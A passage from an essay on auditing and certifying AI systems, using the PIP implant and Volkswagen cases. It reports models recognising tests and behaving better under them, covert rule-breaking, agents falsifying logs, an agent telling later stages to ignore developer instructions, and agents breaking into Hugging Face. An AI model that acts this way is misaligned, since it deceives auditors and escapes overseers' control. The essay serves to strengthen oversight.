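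In *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), TÜV Rheinland argues that it was a victim of a "particularly sophisticated fraud" and points out that its job was to verify PIP's procedures, not to test finished implants. French criminal courts agreed that PIP had defrauded it.

The civil courts took much longer to decide whether TÜV was also at fault. A French court ordered it to pay millions of euros in 2013, but an appeal court cleared it two years later, according to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015). Meanwhile, according to Brick Court Chambers, a group of London barristers, a German patient, Mrs Schmitt, sought €40,000 from TÜV, arguing that delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud.

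Her case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled in 2017 that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise inspections, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records. They did have to act if evidence suggested that a device might not comply with the rules. France's top court ordered a retrial in 2018, as Hielard and Taix (2018) reported. In 2021, an appeal court ordered TÜV to pay €3,000 to each plaintiff, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021).

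In May 2023, the Cour de cassation upheld the finding that TÜV had failed in its duty of vigilance, because the missing gel purchases were an obvious warning sign. It quashed most of the rest of the judgment. The appeal judges had held TÜV responsible for certified implants from April 2001, more than a year before the fraud began. The Cour de cassation sent the case to another appeal court, in Lyon, which would reconsider compensation.

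A companion ruling, the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), concerns auditors from TÜV's French subsidiary. They had played down departures from the approved quality system and recommended keeping the certification, while growing steadily closer to the manufacturer. The court also let buyers outside the EU claim compensation and recognised patients' anxiety as a form of damage. According to Bandon-Tourret and Clarac's *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (2025), the court again held in two 2024 rulings that the certifier could be liable.

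The courts' rule would suit AI auditors reasonably well. They would not have to assume that every developer is lying, but they would have to follow up on inconsistent records. For example, safety tests use computing time, so an auditor could check the number of tests a developer reports against its computing logs. If the developer claims 90 tests but the logs show only enough computing time for 30, the auditor should ask why.

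Liability is a slow and limited protection, though. The ruling on TÜV's fault came in 2023, 13 years after the fraud was discovered. PIP had gone into liquidation within weeks of the discovery, so the certifier was one of the few defendants with money. In February 2023, a French court awarded 13 victims an average of €16,555 each, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023). If all 400,000 women received that much, the bill would be about €6.6 billion. A nonprofit AI evaluator could not pay even a small fraction of this, and few organisations would risk such a bill to audit AI developers without insurance or a cap on their liability.

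### AI models that recognise tests

An AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect them. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins et al., 2025) tested models on 1,000 transcripts and prompts, some from tests and some from real use. Given a random test and a random real conversation, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Newer models are probably better at this.

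A model's ability to recognise tests matters if the model behaves differently when it suspects one. Suppose a model breaks its rules in 10% of tasks when it does not suspect a test, but never when it does, and it recognises 80% of tests. An auditor would see violations in only 2% of tests, a fifth of the true rate.

OpenAI and Apollo Research found evidence of such an effect in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025). They trained OpenAI's o3 model to stop taking covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from its user, and the rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also mentioned more often in its written reasoning that it might be in a test. When the researchers removed this suspicion from its reasoning, covert actions became more common. Some of the improvement may therefore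 have come from the model getting better at recognizing tests.

In *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*, Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026) argue that training encourages models to obey rules only when they would be caught breaking them, like a driver who slows down for speed cameras. Training penalises only the violations that are noticed, so a model that always obeys gets no more reward than one that breaks rules undetected. If an unnoticed violation is the only way to finish a task, the second model gets more reward. They conclude that no behavioural test can show how a model acts when it believes nobody is watching, because a model that behaves well may have recognised the test.

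That conclusion is a good reason not to treat a pass as proof of safety, but a certificate can still be useful if *f* is small. A test still catches a dangerous model that doesn't recognise it is being tested. An auditor can keep *f* down by making tests resemble ordinary work and by checking the model's reasoning for signs that it has recognised a test.

Examining records of what the model did in real use is the closest equivalent of driving the car on the road. If auditors check 3,000 randomly chosen tasks and find no violations, they can be 95% confident that the true violation rate is below 0.1%. This assumes that the auditors would notice a violation and that the model has not falsified the records, which OpenAI's agents sometimes did.

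Baum and colleagues recommend making the most serious violations impossible instead of relying on the model to avoid them. An auditor can then certify the barrier, for example by checking that a test computer has no route to the internet. This check is valid whether or not the model knows it is in a test. The approach works only for dangers that someone can specify in advance, and many useful agents need internet access.

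### Changes after approval and internal use

A car's design stays much the same after approval, but developers change AI systems constantly. OpenAI made five major updates to its GPT-4o model in about a year. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update within days because it made the model too flattering. The company had tested the update before release, but not specifically for flattery. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks.

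Even an unchanged model can start behaving differently. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler on X. The company traced the posts to an update that was live for about 16 hours and changed the code around the model, not the model. A certificate that identified the product only by its model files would have stayed valid. Certificates should also cover the instructions, filters and tools that the developer adds to the model.

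Agents can alter some of these instructions themselves. On long tasks, an agent may summarize its progress for the next stage of the work. Baum and colleagues describe an unreleased OpenAI model that occasionally used these summaries to instruct the next stage to ignore the developer's messages. OpenAI suspects a bug. Whatever the cause, an auditor who reviewed only the starting instructions would have missed those added during the task.

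Release certificates also come too late for models that a company already uses internally. Charnock and colleagues recommend that assessors examine how a developer monitors its internal agents, what those agents have permission to do and whether the models are aligned.

The Hugging Face attack shows why a yearly audit is not enough. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face 46 days after they first reached the internet. A yearly one-day audit on a random date would have had about a one-in-eight chance of falling in that period. An auditor who came later could still have studied the logs, but only after the attack.

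### What a pass means

Gujarat's auditors compared each reading with a legal limit, but AI auditors often have no such limit. An Illinois auditor will judge each developer partly against the developer's own framework, so two companies could get equally good reports after making very different promises. A certificate meant to show safety needs a common minimum standard, and it should state which tests the auditor ran and how much the auditor took on trust.

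Experts do not agree on how to measure some of the dangers, such as long-range autonomy. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures instead of only confirming results from tests the company selected.

Keeping test questions secret makes it harder for developers to train models to pass, but it can't fix a test that measures the wrong thing. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which AI companies compete for high scores. On most benchmarks, secret tests brought scores closer to how well the products satisfied users, but on a few they widened the gap. Because these results come from a simulation, they can suggest problems to look for but not how common those problems are.

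### A checklist for certification schemes

Someone judging a proposed scheme could ask six questions:

1. **Who chooses and pays the auditor?** Ideally, a public body assigns auditors at random from a qualified list and pays them a fixed fee from a levy on developers. If developers choose, they should at least be unable to drop an auditor because of a bad report.

2. **Does anyone recheck the audits?** Another team should repeat a random sample of tests without warning and publish how often it disagrees with the auditor. It should also use different methods, including records of real use, to catch models that recognise the standard tests. After the PIP scandal, the European Commission recommended unannounced audits of medical-device makers, and EU law now requires them at least once every five years. An AI scheme would need them far more often.

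3. **What can the auditor see?** It needs access to internal models, logs and staff as well as the finished product. It should be able to run tests of its own choosing, and to check the developer's claims with outsiders such as cloud providers. One call to the gel supplier could have exposed PIP.

4. **Can the auditor publish a failure?** If failed audits stay secret, a developer can keep trying. A cheat with a 50% chance of passing each audit has an 87.5% chance of passing at least one of three, if the results are independent. A public register should therefore list every audit that a developer starts, including those it abandons. The auditor should also be free to say whether any redactions affect its conclusions.

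5. **Who pays if a certificate is false?** Besides ending a lying developer's safe harbour, the scheme should make an auditor that ignored clear warning signs liable to the people harmed, with enough insurance to make the threat real. Auditors who took reasonable care and were still deceived should not face ruin.

6. **Who can withdraw the certificate, and how quickly?** The power should belong to someone who does not depend on the developer for income. That body should be able to suspend a certificate within days when evidence of danger appears, and to refuse a new one while questions remain unanswered. Volkswagen gave regulators excuses for more than a year, and confessed only when it could not get approval for its next cars.
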